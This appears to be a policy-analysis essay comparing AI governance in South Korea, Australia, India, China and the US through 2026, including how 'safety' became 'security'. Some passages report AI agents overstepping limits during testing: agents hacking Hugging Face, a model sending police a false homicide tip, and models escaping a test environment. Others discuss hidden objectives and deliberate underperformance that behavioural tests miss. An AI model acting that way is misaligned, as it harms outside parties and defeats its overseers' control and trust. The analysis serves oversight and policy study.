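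- Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

The government set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's order and the American state laws. The act doesn't list the risks that developers of such models must look for, so it covers misuse and loss of control only if officials and companies interpret a general duty to include them. It also exempts AI used solely for national defence or security.

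The maximum fine under the Korean law is only 30 million won, or about US$20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. California can fine a large developer fifty times as much for a single violation. The commentators whom Kraus cites were right that the Korean law is friendlier to innovation than the EU's, but its duties began to apply to employers' hiring software almost two years before the EU's postponed rules for such software are due to start.

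The Basic Act also provides for an AI safety institute, which gives the one South Korea opened in November 2024 a basis in statute that the British and American institutes lacked. The South Korean institute has also kept its name.

### Australia and India

Australia is the clearest case outside Europe of a government abandoning planned AI rules. In September 2024 the industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. The guardrails would have required developers and users of these systems to test them, manage risks, keep humans in control, tell people about AI decisions, let them contest the results, and show that they had complied.

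In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on mandatory guardrails until officials had checked where existing law fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 followed much the same reasoning, relying on consumer, privacy, discrimination and sector-specific law instead of a general set of mandatory guardrails. This may be adequate when a shop's chatbot misleads customers, because consumer law already forbids that. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, because the developer may be abroad and no Australian regulator is responsible for examining the model before release.

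In October 2025 the Australian government replaced its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, which had ten guardrails, with the shorter *Guidance for AI Adoption*, dropping "safety" from the title. The next month it announced an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding, to begin work in early 2026. Australia had belonged to the international network of such institutes since 2024 without having one of its own. The institute is to monitor and test advanced systems and advise ministers and regulators, but it cannot stop a release. General duties on companies are no longer in prospect.

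Industry codes that Australia's online safety regulator registered in 2025 require providers of AI companion chatbots to keep sexual content and material encouraging self-harm away from minors. Providers that break the codes can face large fines. Along with Canada's Bill C-34 and the EU's new bans, the codes suggest that rules protecting children were the easiest AI safety rules to pass in these years.

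India retreated earlier, almost a year before the Paris summit. On 1 March 2024 the technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public. Start-ups objected, and lawyers questioned whether the advisory had legal force. Two weeks later the ministry issued a new version without the permission requirement.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend against a separate AI law for now. One of their seven principles is called "Innovation over Restraint", and another covers safety, resilience and sustainability. The risks they list are malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, threats to national security and loss of control. This list is broader than anything governments agreed to at the New Delhi summit three months later. But the guidelines are not binding, and they rely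 mostly on voluntary measures and existing law.

India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, days before the Paris summit, as a hub that works through universities and other partners. Under the guidelines, the institute is to research risks and develop tests. The binding rules India has added are about false content. Since February 2026, they have required platforms to label realistic AI-made images, audio and video, and to take down unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The labels help people who would otherwise be deceived. The short deadline also gives officials a good deal of power over speech, since platforms have little time to question an order.

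### The two meanings of *anquan*

A switch from "safety" to "security" is hard to identify in Chinese policy because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The renaming of Britain's AISI caused much comment in English, but the old and new names are the same under the usual Chinese translation.

Zhao shows that the Chinese terms for functional safety, information security and cybersecurity all use *anquan*, as do the Chinese names of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Some Chinese vehicle standards have "information *anquan*" in the Chinese title and "cybersecurity" in the English one. Engineers know the difference between a malfunction and an attack, but they have to rely on context or add an explanation each time to show which they mean.

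This can cause practical mistakes. In one of Zhao's examples, a company claims its self-driving car has a safeguard against every hazard it has identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car's perception system works. If the review documents call this just an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask whether the company listed enough hazards and forget to ask how it protects its updates. Zhao proposes that technical writing use *anbao*, which already refers to guarding people and buildings, to mean security. The official names of laws and standards would stay the same.

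*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so the English names of Chinese policies and institutions reflect translators' choices. The word appears in the Chinese names of both the AI Safety Governance Framework and the national standards committee on cybersecurity, which published it, but translators chose "safety" for the framework and "security" for the committee. Around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its English name also differs from its Chinese name, which puts "development" first and calls it a research network. The English names therefore don't show that China kept "safety" while Britain gave it up, or that the Chinese government prioritised safety over development.

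Comparing what policies are meant to prevent works better than comparing whether they use the word "safety" or "security." The Chinese term *anquan* can mean either, and in Chinese policy it extends to the security of the state and its political order, well beyond what either English word meant at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

### China's framework and its binding rules

Chinese texts seem to have become more explicit about extreme risks after 2024. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, had raised the possibility that a future system might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control part of its guiding principles and called for humans to keep ultimate control of AI systems. By then the summit and G7 leaders' statements no longer mentioned the subject.

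On misuse, version 2.0 warns that AI could give people knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons that they would otherwise lack, and could help with cyberattacks. It also covers discrimination, false information, errors in AI outputs, damage to employment and emotional dependence on AI. It includes all five types of risk and adds a method for grading risks by what a system is used for, how capable it is and how widely people use it.

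The framework is guidance for companies, researchers and standard-setters, with no penalties. A Chinese developer that never tested its model for self-replication would not break the law by ignoring it. The framework matters because it may lead to technical standards, which the same committee drafts and regulators can use when they examine a product.

China's binding rules are narrower and mostly older. They have come one type of service at a time:

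| Subject | In force since |
| --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 |
| Generative AI services offered to the public | August 2023 |
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2025 |
| Human-like interactive services | July 2026 |

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a company that offers a chatbot to the public to take steps against discrimination in its training data and outputs, protect personal information and remove illegal content. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also go through a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that threatens state power. The process that might catch a discriminatory answer also catches a politically unwelcome one, so the wide coverage of "false information"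 in China's rules is partly censorship.

China's rules on human-like services cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft that the internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over if a user talked of suicide. It also included special protections for children and the elderly. Canada's Bill C-34 is aimed at much the same products, but it was still waiting for debate after the Chinese rules had come into force.

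None of these binding rules directly addresses loss of control. The measures on generative AI exclude research and development that a company has not opened to the public, the stage at which the agents in the Hugging Face attack escaped. Chinese officials describe the risk prominently, but the enforceable duties concern finished services and the information those services give people. On this risk, China's position is therefore closer to that of Western governments than the framework's language suggests.

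China also pursued growth throughout, but it expanded AI regulation at the same time instead of replacing it. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published an "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI across the economy, which aimed for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption in key areas by 2027. The State Council had listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The government kept adding specific rules, however, and from January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law provided for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

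### Planned rules and existing rules

Most of these governments gave up plans, and none of the six repealed an AI statute that was in force. Canada's act never passed, Australia's guardrails never got beyond a proposal, and China's comprehensive law had not reached its legislature. India withdrew a requirement it had issued, though the requirement's legal force was doubtful. People lost protections they had reason to expect, particularly against biased decisions in Canada and Australia, but Trump's revocation was different in kind because it ended a reporting duty that companies had already begun to obey.

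The table uses the end of 2024 as its starting point, except for India, where the main withdrawal came earlier that year.

| Country | Change in wording | Change in coverage | Planned or withdrawn rules | Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Away from safety in 2025, back to it in 2026 | More money for testing and research; duties on chatbots proposed | Act on high-impact AI lapsed | Kept "safety" |
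| Australia | Towards adoption, with "safety" kept for the institute | New testing body; binding codes to protect children | Ten mandatory guardrails dropped | New, with "safety" in its name |
| Japan | Towards promotion | Slightly wider; officials can investigate and advise but not punish | Party members' draft for large developers not taken up | Kept "safety" |
| India | Towards innovation, with loss of control and bias named | Wider for deepfakes; voluntary for most other risks | Permission requirement withdrawn in March 2024 | New, with "safety" in its name |
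| South Korea | Little change; development and trust together | Wider; duties on high-impact AI and large models, with low fines | None | Kept "safety", with a basis in statute |
| China | English contrast does not apply; loss of control more prominent | Wider for labels and human-like services; guidance only on loss of control | Comprehensive AI law left out of the 2025 plan | Research network with *anquan* in its name |

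## The United States federal government in 2026

At the end of 2025, the federal government relied on voluntary agreements between AI developers and CAISI, the testing office within NIST, to find out what new models could do. Then Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can carry out cyberattacks. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal wrote that such models had thrown the administration's hands-off AI strategy "into disarray" (reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

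An AI model that finds flaws in widely used software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, depending on who gets it first. Repairs take time to write and longer to install, especially at a small hospital or local water company without security staff, so giving defenders the model a few weeks before attackers get it helps them a lot. Officials who had no patience for talk of "safety" could accept this argument because it concerned attacks on the country's computers.

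Trump was expected to sign an order on such models on 21 May but dropped it at short notice. The White House had already invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists two notable differences. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, so their objections seem to have had some effect. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

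### How Executive Order 14409 works

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military and civilian federal systems. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials and willing companies find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes.

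One section deals with the models themselves:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
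4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part. Trump also specified that the section may not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even if the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, the section would not let the agency block the model's release.

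The administration had other ways to restrict a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that lawmakers consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to comply. After seeing this happen to a competitor, a company may not regard the 30-day review as entirely voluntary.

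The order is stronger than Biden's in one respect, because officials can examine the model under Trump's framework, while Biden required companies to report the results of their own tests. But CAISI already had agreements for that kind of access. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The biggest change was therefore who does the testing. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

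### The risks outside the order

Executive Order 14409 does not contain the word "safety", and it uses "risk" only in the phrase "insider-risk". More importantly, it would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus, because the NSA's tests for covered frontier models measure cyber capability. Biden's order would have required the company that trained such a model to report the results of any biological tests. Under Trump's order, the government would learn of them only if the company volunteered them or CAISI tested the model under a separate agreement.

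The administration did act against biological misuse elsewhere. Science reported that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to *Our Picks*, Homeland Security Newswire's list of recent articles. Such rules make it harder to obtain the material for a weapon, whichever AI model someone has consulted, but they don't settle how much help the model may give.

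The order also does not cover loss of control, even though the most worrying agents are good at hacking. A test of cyber capability measures whether a model can break into a network when told to, so two equally skilled models would get the same result even if only one of them ever attacked a stranger's server on its own initiative.

Three days later, Trump addressed control more directly in a memorandum on AI for national security. He wanted the AI systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum protects the government as a customer but places no duty on developers that don't sell to those agencies.

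The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes after breaking in. This addresses misuse adequately but addresses loss of control poorly, because hacking laws generally require intent, and a developer whose agent escapes from a test did not intend the break-in. The order contains nothing about discrimination, false information or product failures.

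McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order a notable evolution in the administration's position. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent continuation of the shift from AI safety to AI security. Both descriptions are fair. The government took on a risk that in 2025 it had left largely to a small office, but its coverage was still narrower than in 2023, applying to only part of one of the five types of risk and only to companies that agreed to take part.

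The cyber tests and the framework for developers were due by 1 August. Officials finalised the framework that month but did not publish it. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a public list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let companies train their models to do well or badly on them. It is harder to justify for the scheme's rules, because without them outsiders cannot tell how many models, if any, the NSA's threshold covers. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that coverage would depend on how narrowly officials wrote the criteria, whether major developers joined and whether the review was long enough.

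### The summer's incidents and the White House accord

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive. About half affected an outside party, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In another case, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and no one noticed for 72 days.

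On 29 September Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House, where he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit named the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models.

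An audit could catch the sort of carelessness behind some of the incidents. According to the TechRadar piece, a misunderstanding with a partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An outsider checking the set-up might well have noticed. But a company can break the accord without legal penalty, and the AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

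The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter suggests that such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, a court asks what a careful company would have done. If six leading firms have promised outside audits, a seventh that skipped them would find it harder to argue that it was careful. This would take years and at least one lawsuit, so it is a poor substitute for a duty to prevent harm.

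### Super intelligence as a legal synonym

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 the same day. The order, reprinted in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law permits. Agencies don't have to change older regulations, contracts or grants.

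His stated reasons concern the technology's image. Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House said the new term conveys what today's systems can do. The Hindustan Times interpreted the change as an attempt to improve public opinion and cited a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

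For now, "super intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" under the order. The order adopts the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. Researchers and campaigners had long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, which is roughly what the backbench bill in Britain would ban. The federal term covers that hypothetical system, but also a bank's program for predicting who will repay a loan.

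This is the clearest case since 2024 of a change of label alone. The order neither assigns agencies new risks nor removes any, and it imposes nothing on companies. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House regarded anyone who still used the old term as "THE ENEMY", but Arnold & Porter noted that he did not identify any penalty.

The agencies complied quickly. NIST retitled its 2017 web page about AI *Super intelligence*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the office's programmes, contracts and partnerships would continue as before.

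The order could change coverage through a new legal definition. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose one and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most powerful systems, any law that relies on the current definition might stop applying to the loan program. If Congress adopted a broader one, those laws would cover more. Mondaq expects the proposal to follow themes from a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council, in which he praised American work on testing models and opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

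The 60 days ended on 28 November. There was no sign of a published proposal in the first days of December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the text to the president but not to publish it.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

By mid-October CAISI also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The AP reported on 8 November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That is not literally true, because CAISSI had helped to publish guidance three weeks earlier.

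The Wall Street Journal reported more precisely in June that, in the week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. CAISI continued to test models internally and to work with other agencies. In May, while the order was still being drafted, the White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Later in its story, the AP similarly describes the missing documents as reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. Members of Congress began asking about the documents in August.

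Federal agencies continued to work on methods for testing AI. On 7 August NIST, CAISI's parent institute, published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which addresses the need for different tests for different uses of AI. On 16 October the NSA (2026), CAISSI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance for organisations that train or test AI agents, covering incidents in which an agent acts without instruction. CAISSI has also produced a benchmark that tests models on chemistry. On 24 November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much better people do at a task when AI helps them.

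CAISI still tells the public how to test a model but no longer reports how particular models did. A company choosing an AI agent cannot get from it a new comparison like its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. Britain's AISI kept publishing results for named models in 2026.

There is a case for keeping some results secret, because a report that one model is unusually good at breaking into banks could help criminals choose a model. But this does not apply to every result in the DeepSeek report. For example, customers need to know how often a model obeyed a stranger's instructions, and attackers can find this out by trying. The officials' reason has also weakened with time. They asked for a halt while the order was being implemented, but the reports had not resumed three months after the officials finalised the framework.

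The October guidance is important because in it federal officials again acknowledged the risk of loss of control, which neither CAISI's six original tasks nor the order of 2 June had mentioned. The guidance tells developers to prepare for this risk, but they have no duty to comply. According to TechRadar, it also leaves out agents that an outsider has hijacked, because the agencies treat these as acting on instructions. The three agencies, two of which are devoted to security, thus limited the guidance to roughly what engineers call safety, as distinct from security.

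### CAISSI's money, directors and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the AP. By comparison, the Pentagon awarded a single order worth $821 million in July for work on a data platform. To estimate what CAISI's tasks would cost, the think tank IFP sorted them into four areas, which included bringing experts on frontier AI into government and developing tests that can show whether a model gives meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. Both are expensive because the people who can do this work can earn far more at the companies whose models they would test.

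Some of those companies wanted a stronger office, and in June OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since it knew CAISI's staff and might have expected the security agencies to be slower or stricter. The Wall Street Journal quoted analysts who thought companies would have that worry. Still, OpenAI's request suggests that industry wasn't simply trying to get rid of scrutiny. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned instead that overzealous testing by any agency could slow new products.

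CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In April a former Anthropic researcher took the job, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since July NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run CAISI, so it had no permanent head during the months when the agents' break-ins came to light.

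Two former government officials told the AP anonymously that CAISI officials were asked in the autumn to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The claim is plausible because White House officials had already told CAISI what it could publish and which partners it could announce, but the details are uncertain.

Critics fear that the White House could tone down or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the office attention and money. Both could happen, but the stronger reason for concern is that CAISSI's results are now secret. Only officials and the developer see them, so other researchers can't repeat the tests and notice if a conclusion has changed for political reasons.

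Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the AP what role remains for government testing if the largest companies are also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that CAISI is somewhat more independent than a private evaluator, which can lose its contract with the company. But both need the company's permission to see a model before release.

### The security agencies take the lead

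Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Trump said the force would keep the United States dominant in AI. He has also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks of AI.

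Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the AP that appointing Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, and that this framing overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's membership partly counters this, since his commission protects consumers. But the commission voted in July to seek comments on overriding state laws against discrimination, such as Colorado's, so his membership does little to address Toh's concern about civil rights.

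The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the founding memorandum lists the threats as foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. These are all cases of misuse, except where a company breaks the law by accident. The task force also takes over the work of an earlier one announced in January, apparently the one Trump created to challenge state AI laws, so the same lawyers will coordinate cases against criminals who use AI and lawsuits against states that regulate it.

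On 2 December the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reported that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some methods now in use. The agencies and the companies examined the discoveries together, and the agencies concluded that they pose no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies expect criminals and hostile states to have similar capabilities eventually, so they want banks, hospitals and other critical services to upgrade sooner.

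In this episode, the new policy worked more or less as intended. Companies told the government about a dangerous capability, and officials assessed it and warned the people who would have to act. This process depended on the companies' cooperation, and the statement does not list the affected methods. The federal government had no comparable effort in 2026 to help hospitals find out whether their diagnostic software misses tumours, or to help applicants wrongly rejected by software.

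### Federal coverage in December 2026

The table shows what changed from the end of 2025.

| Risk | Wording | Mandate | Instrument | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Far more prominent, mostly as cybersecurity | NSA put in charge of judging models' cyber capability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days; new rules on ordering synthetic DNA | More cyber work; assessments of named models no longer public |
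| Loss of control | Back in the October guidance, absent from Order 14409 | Guidance from CAISSI, NSA and CISA, but no task in Order 14409 | Voluntary guidance; voluntary accord on controls and audits | Extent of testing unknown |
| Product failures | Little change | Little change | Existing law | Draft NIST framework for evaluating AI systems |
| Discrimination and other harm to rights | Absent from both orders | No new task | Existing civil rights law | No sign of new work by CAISSI |
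| Manipulation and false information | Absent from both orders | Fraud among the Justice Department task force's subjects | Existing criminal law | No sign of new work by CAISSI |

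## What the change of words did: studies and arguments

Words and coverage can change separately, as they did in Britain and the United States, but the change in words may still have had effects. Some researchers have measured the content of large sets of policy documents, and others have argued about how the language of security affects policy.

### Three studies of policy texts

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined which words appear near "safety" in American, European and Chinese policy documents. The documents date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Guo and Zhang moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts, recorded which terms appeared in it together, and scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

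NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 1 if the two words only occur together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they share a window less often than they would by chance.

In the European texts, the word closest to "safety" was "health" (0.52). In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), then "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24), with "evaluation" and "rights" almost as close. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things: certifying a product in the EU, making a system reliable in the United States, and keeping a service from disturbing social order in China. They consider this a deeper obstacle to cooperation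 than rivalry between the governments.

The European result looks solid, because 715 of the 975 windows that contain "health" also contain "safety". The American result doesn't look solid, because "robustness" and "reliability" each occur in exactly 15 windows. If the window moves one word at a time, as the counts suggest, a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows, so both scores seem to come from a single mention of each word. "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety" and is better evidence of what American officials meant, though its score is only 0.18. Guo and Zhang also treat the three years as one period, so their results can't show whether the American meaning changed when Trump replaced Biden.

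*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) measured subject matter instead. The researchers chose 91 documents, mostly American, to represent five kinds of policy: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and "safety and security". They also wrote 31 short descriptions of what these policies contain, such as export controls or testing before deployment, and refined them through interviews with 24 experts. An AI model turned each description, and each 200-word passage of the documents, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The smaller the angle between two vectors, the more similar the texts. A document's score on each description comes from the passage most similar to that description.

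The 20 documents that Carvão and colleagues chose as models of safety policy scored an average of 53.3 out of 100 on safety and security, and 54.7 on national security. The scores are close partly because the descriptions of both categories include cybersecurity. The team also sorted 883 documents from the AGORA database using its own method and two commercial language models. The three sets of results broadly agreed on antitrust, industrial policy and civil rights, and differed mainly over whether to class documents as safety or national security. If a study found a shift from safety to national security after 2024, the result might therefore be due to its method of classification.

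Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national AI strategies by hand, recording the goals, approaches and principles in each. Of these, 68 included ethical use of AI as a principle, and 59 aimed at leadership in AI. Only 23 had a goal concerning human rights, and 15 had one concerning national security. The national security figure may be too low, because governments often put defence in a separate strategy. All the strategies were in English, only five date from 2025, and the coding scheme has no category for safety frameworks. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what happened after the Paris summit, but they show that only a minority of strategies had human rights goals in the years before it.

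### Why counting words cannot show coverage

Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores measure whether a topic is present, not the legal force of a provision. Their method does not distinguish a rule that promotes something from one that restricts or exempts it. The EU AI Act, for example, scores 52.9 on national security even though it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A law that requires companies to report tests for self-replication and a law that repeals that requirement could get almost the same score.

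Simple word counts are even less reliable. Trump's order ending the federal reporting duty hardly mentions AI, so a count would miss the largest American loss of coverage in 2025. After his order on "super intelligence", the count of "artificial intelligence" in new federal documents would fall sharply, even where the same officials are doing the same work.

Mapping laws to types of risk is an improvement if researchers read what each provision requires and who must comply. They still need budgets, staff lists and enforcement records to learn what happens in practice.

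### Securitisation

Guo and Zhang draw on securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. According to the theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the state, and the audience accepts this. The government can then take measures that would normally meet resistance, and decisions tend to move to the people who deal with threats.

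Suppose inspectors find poison in a city's water. Normally they would publish their results, and the water company could dispute them. If the president calls the poisoning a possible attack, an intelligence agency may take over and classify the results. The water is just as dangerous, but different people now decide what to do about it, and the public knows less.

American policy in 2026 fits securitisation theory's account of who decides, because intelligence officials took over much of the work and the public learned less about individual models. The evidence on extraordinary powers is mixed, because Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licensing but his administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. Securitisation began before the vocabulary changed, since Biden had already used a defence production law to compel reports from developers while calling his policy "safe, secure,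 and trustworthy".

Britain fits this pattern less well, because AISI has published more since it became a security institute. Guo and Zhang think securitisation theory neglects what happens after people accept a threat, when existing institutions work it into their own routines. That may explain the contrast, because Britain left the work with a research institute in its technology department.

### The argument that only the label changed

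One view is that the change of words was cosmetic, because a government addresses a risk through the work its staff do, whatever it calls that work. The British and American institutes went on testing models for much the same dangers after they were renamed.

This is right about misuse and loss of control in Britain, but it leaves out that bias was removed from AISI's remit. In the United States, testing was also only one part of federal coverage, alongside the reporting duty that Trump ended.

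Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, raise a more basic objection to taking comfort from continued testing. Most tests record what a model does, so a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as one that has no such objective. These tests can show that a model can write a working cyberattack, but not that it has no hidden aims. AISI's search for deliberate underperformance has the same limit, because it might have missed a model that held back without saying so.

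Examining a model's internal activity may help. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple classifiers trained on that activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But the experiments required access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely get, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

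Their objection applies equally to the tests of 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names. It is a good reason to doubt that testing alone covers loss of control, but it isn't evidence that the new names made coverage worse.

### The argument that rights lost and misuse stayed

A more critical argument accepts that testing continued and asks whom it protects:

1. In 2023, "safety" covered both hostile acts and unintended harm, such as biased decisions.
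2. "Security" suggests an attacker or a threat to the nation, and a biased hiring program usually involves neither.
3. Officials who rewrite a remit around security therefore have little reason to keep bias in it.
4. No other public body takes over the work with comparable means.

If all this is true, the change of words moved protection away from individuals and towards the state and its critical systems.

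The outcome in Britain and the United States matches this closely. Both governments kept misuse in their institutes' remits and left out discrimination. The best objection is that the word "security" did not cause the loss. The EU kept the word "safety" and still postponed its rules for hiring software. Colorado repealed its law against algorithmic discrimination amid lawsuits about free speech and equal protection, not to concentrate on security threats. The national strategies also suggest that rights had weak support before the wording changed.

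The argument is therefore right about who lost protection, but the word "security" had less effect than it implies. The word gave British and American officials a respectable reason to leave out work that they had never done much of or disliked on other grounds. Governments elsewhere dropped or delayed similar protections without using the word.

### "Safety co-option" and the standard of acceptable risk

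Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of AISI's military partnership, developed her view more fully with a colleague at the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, mainly criticise AI companies and "AI safety" organisations, not the governments that renamed institutes. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Whether a system is safe enough depends on how much risk of death or damage people will accept in return for its benefits.
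2. In a democracy, representatives and regulators should settle that question, while engineers measure the risk.
3. Governments have not set such limits for AI, so developers set their own.
4. Developers invoke an arms race with China to argue that slow adoption is worse than accidents.
5. They also use established safety terms loosely, so a system can appear to have passed a check that it never underwent.

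Armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure then accept systems that older standards would have ruled out. Because military standards influence civilian ones, the lower standard may spread to civilian systems.

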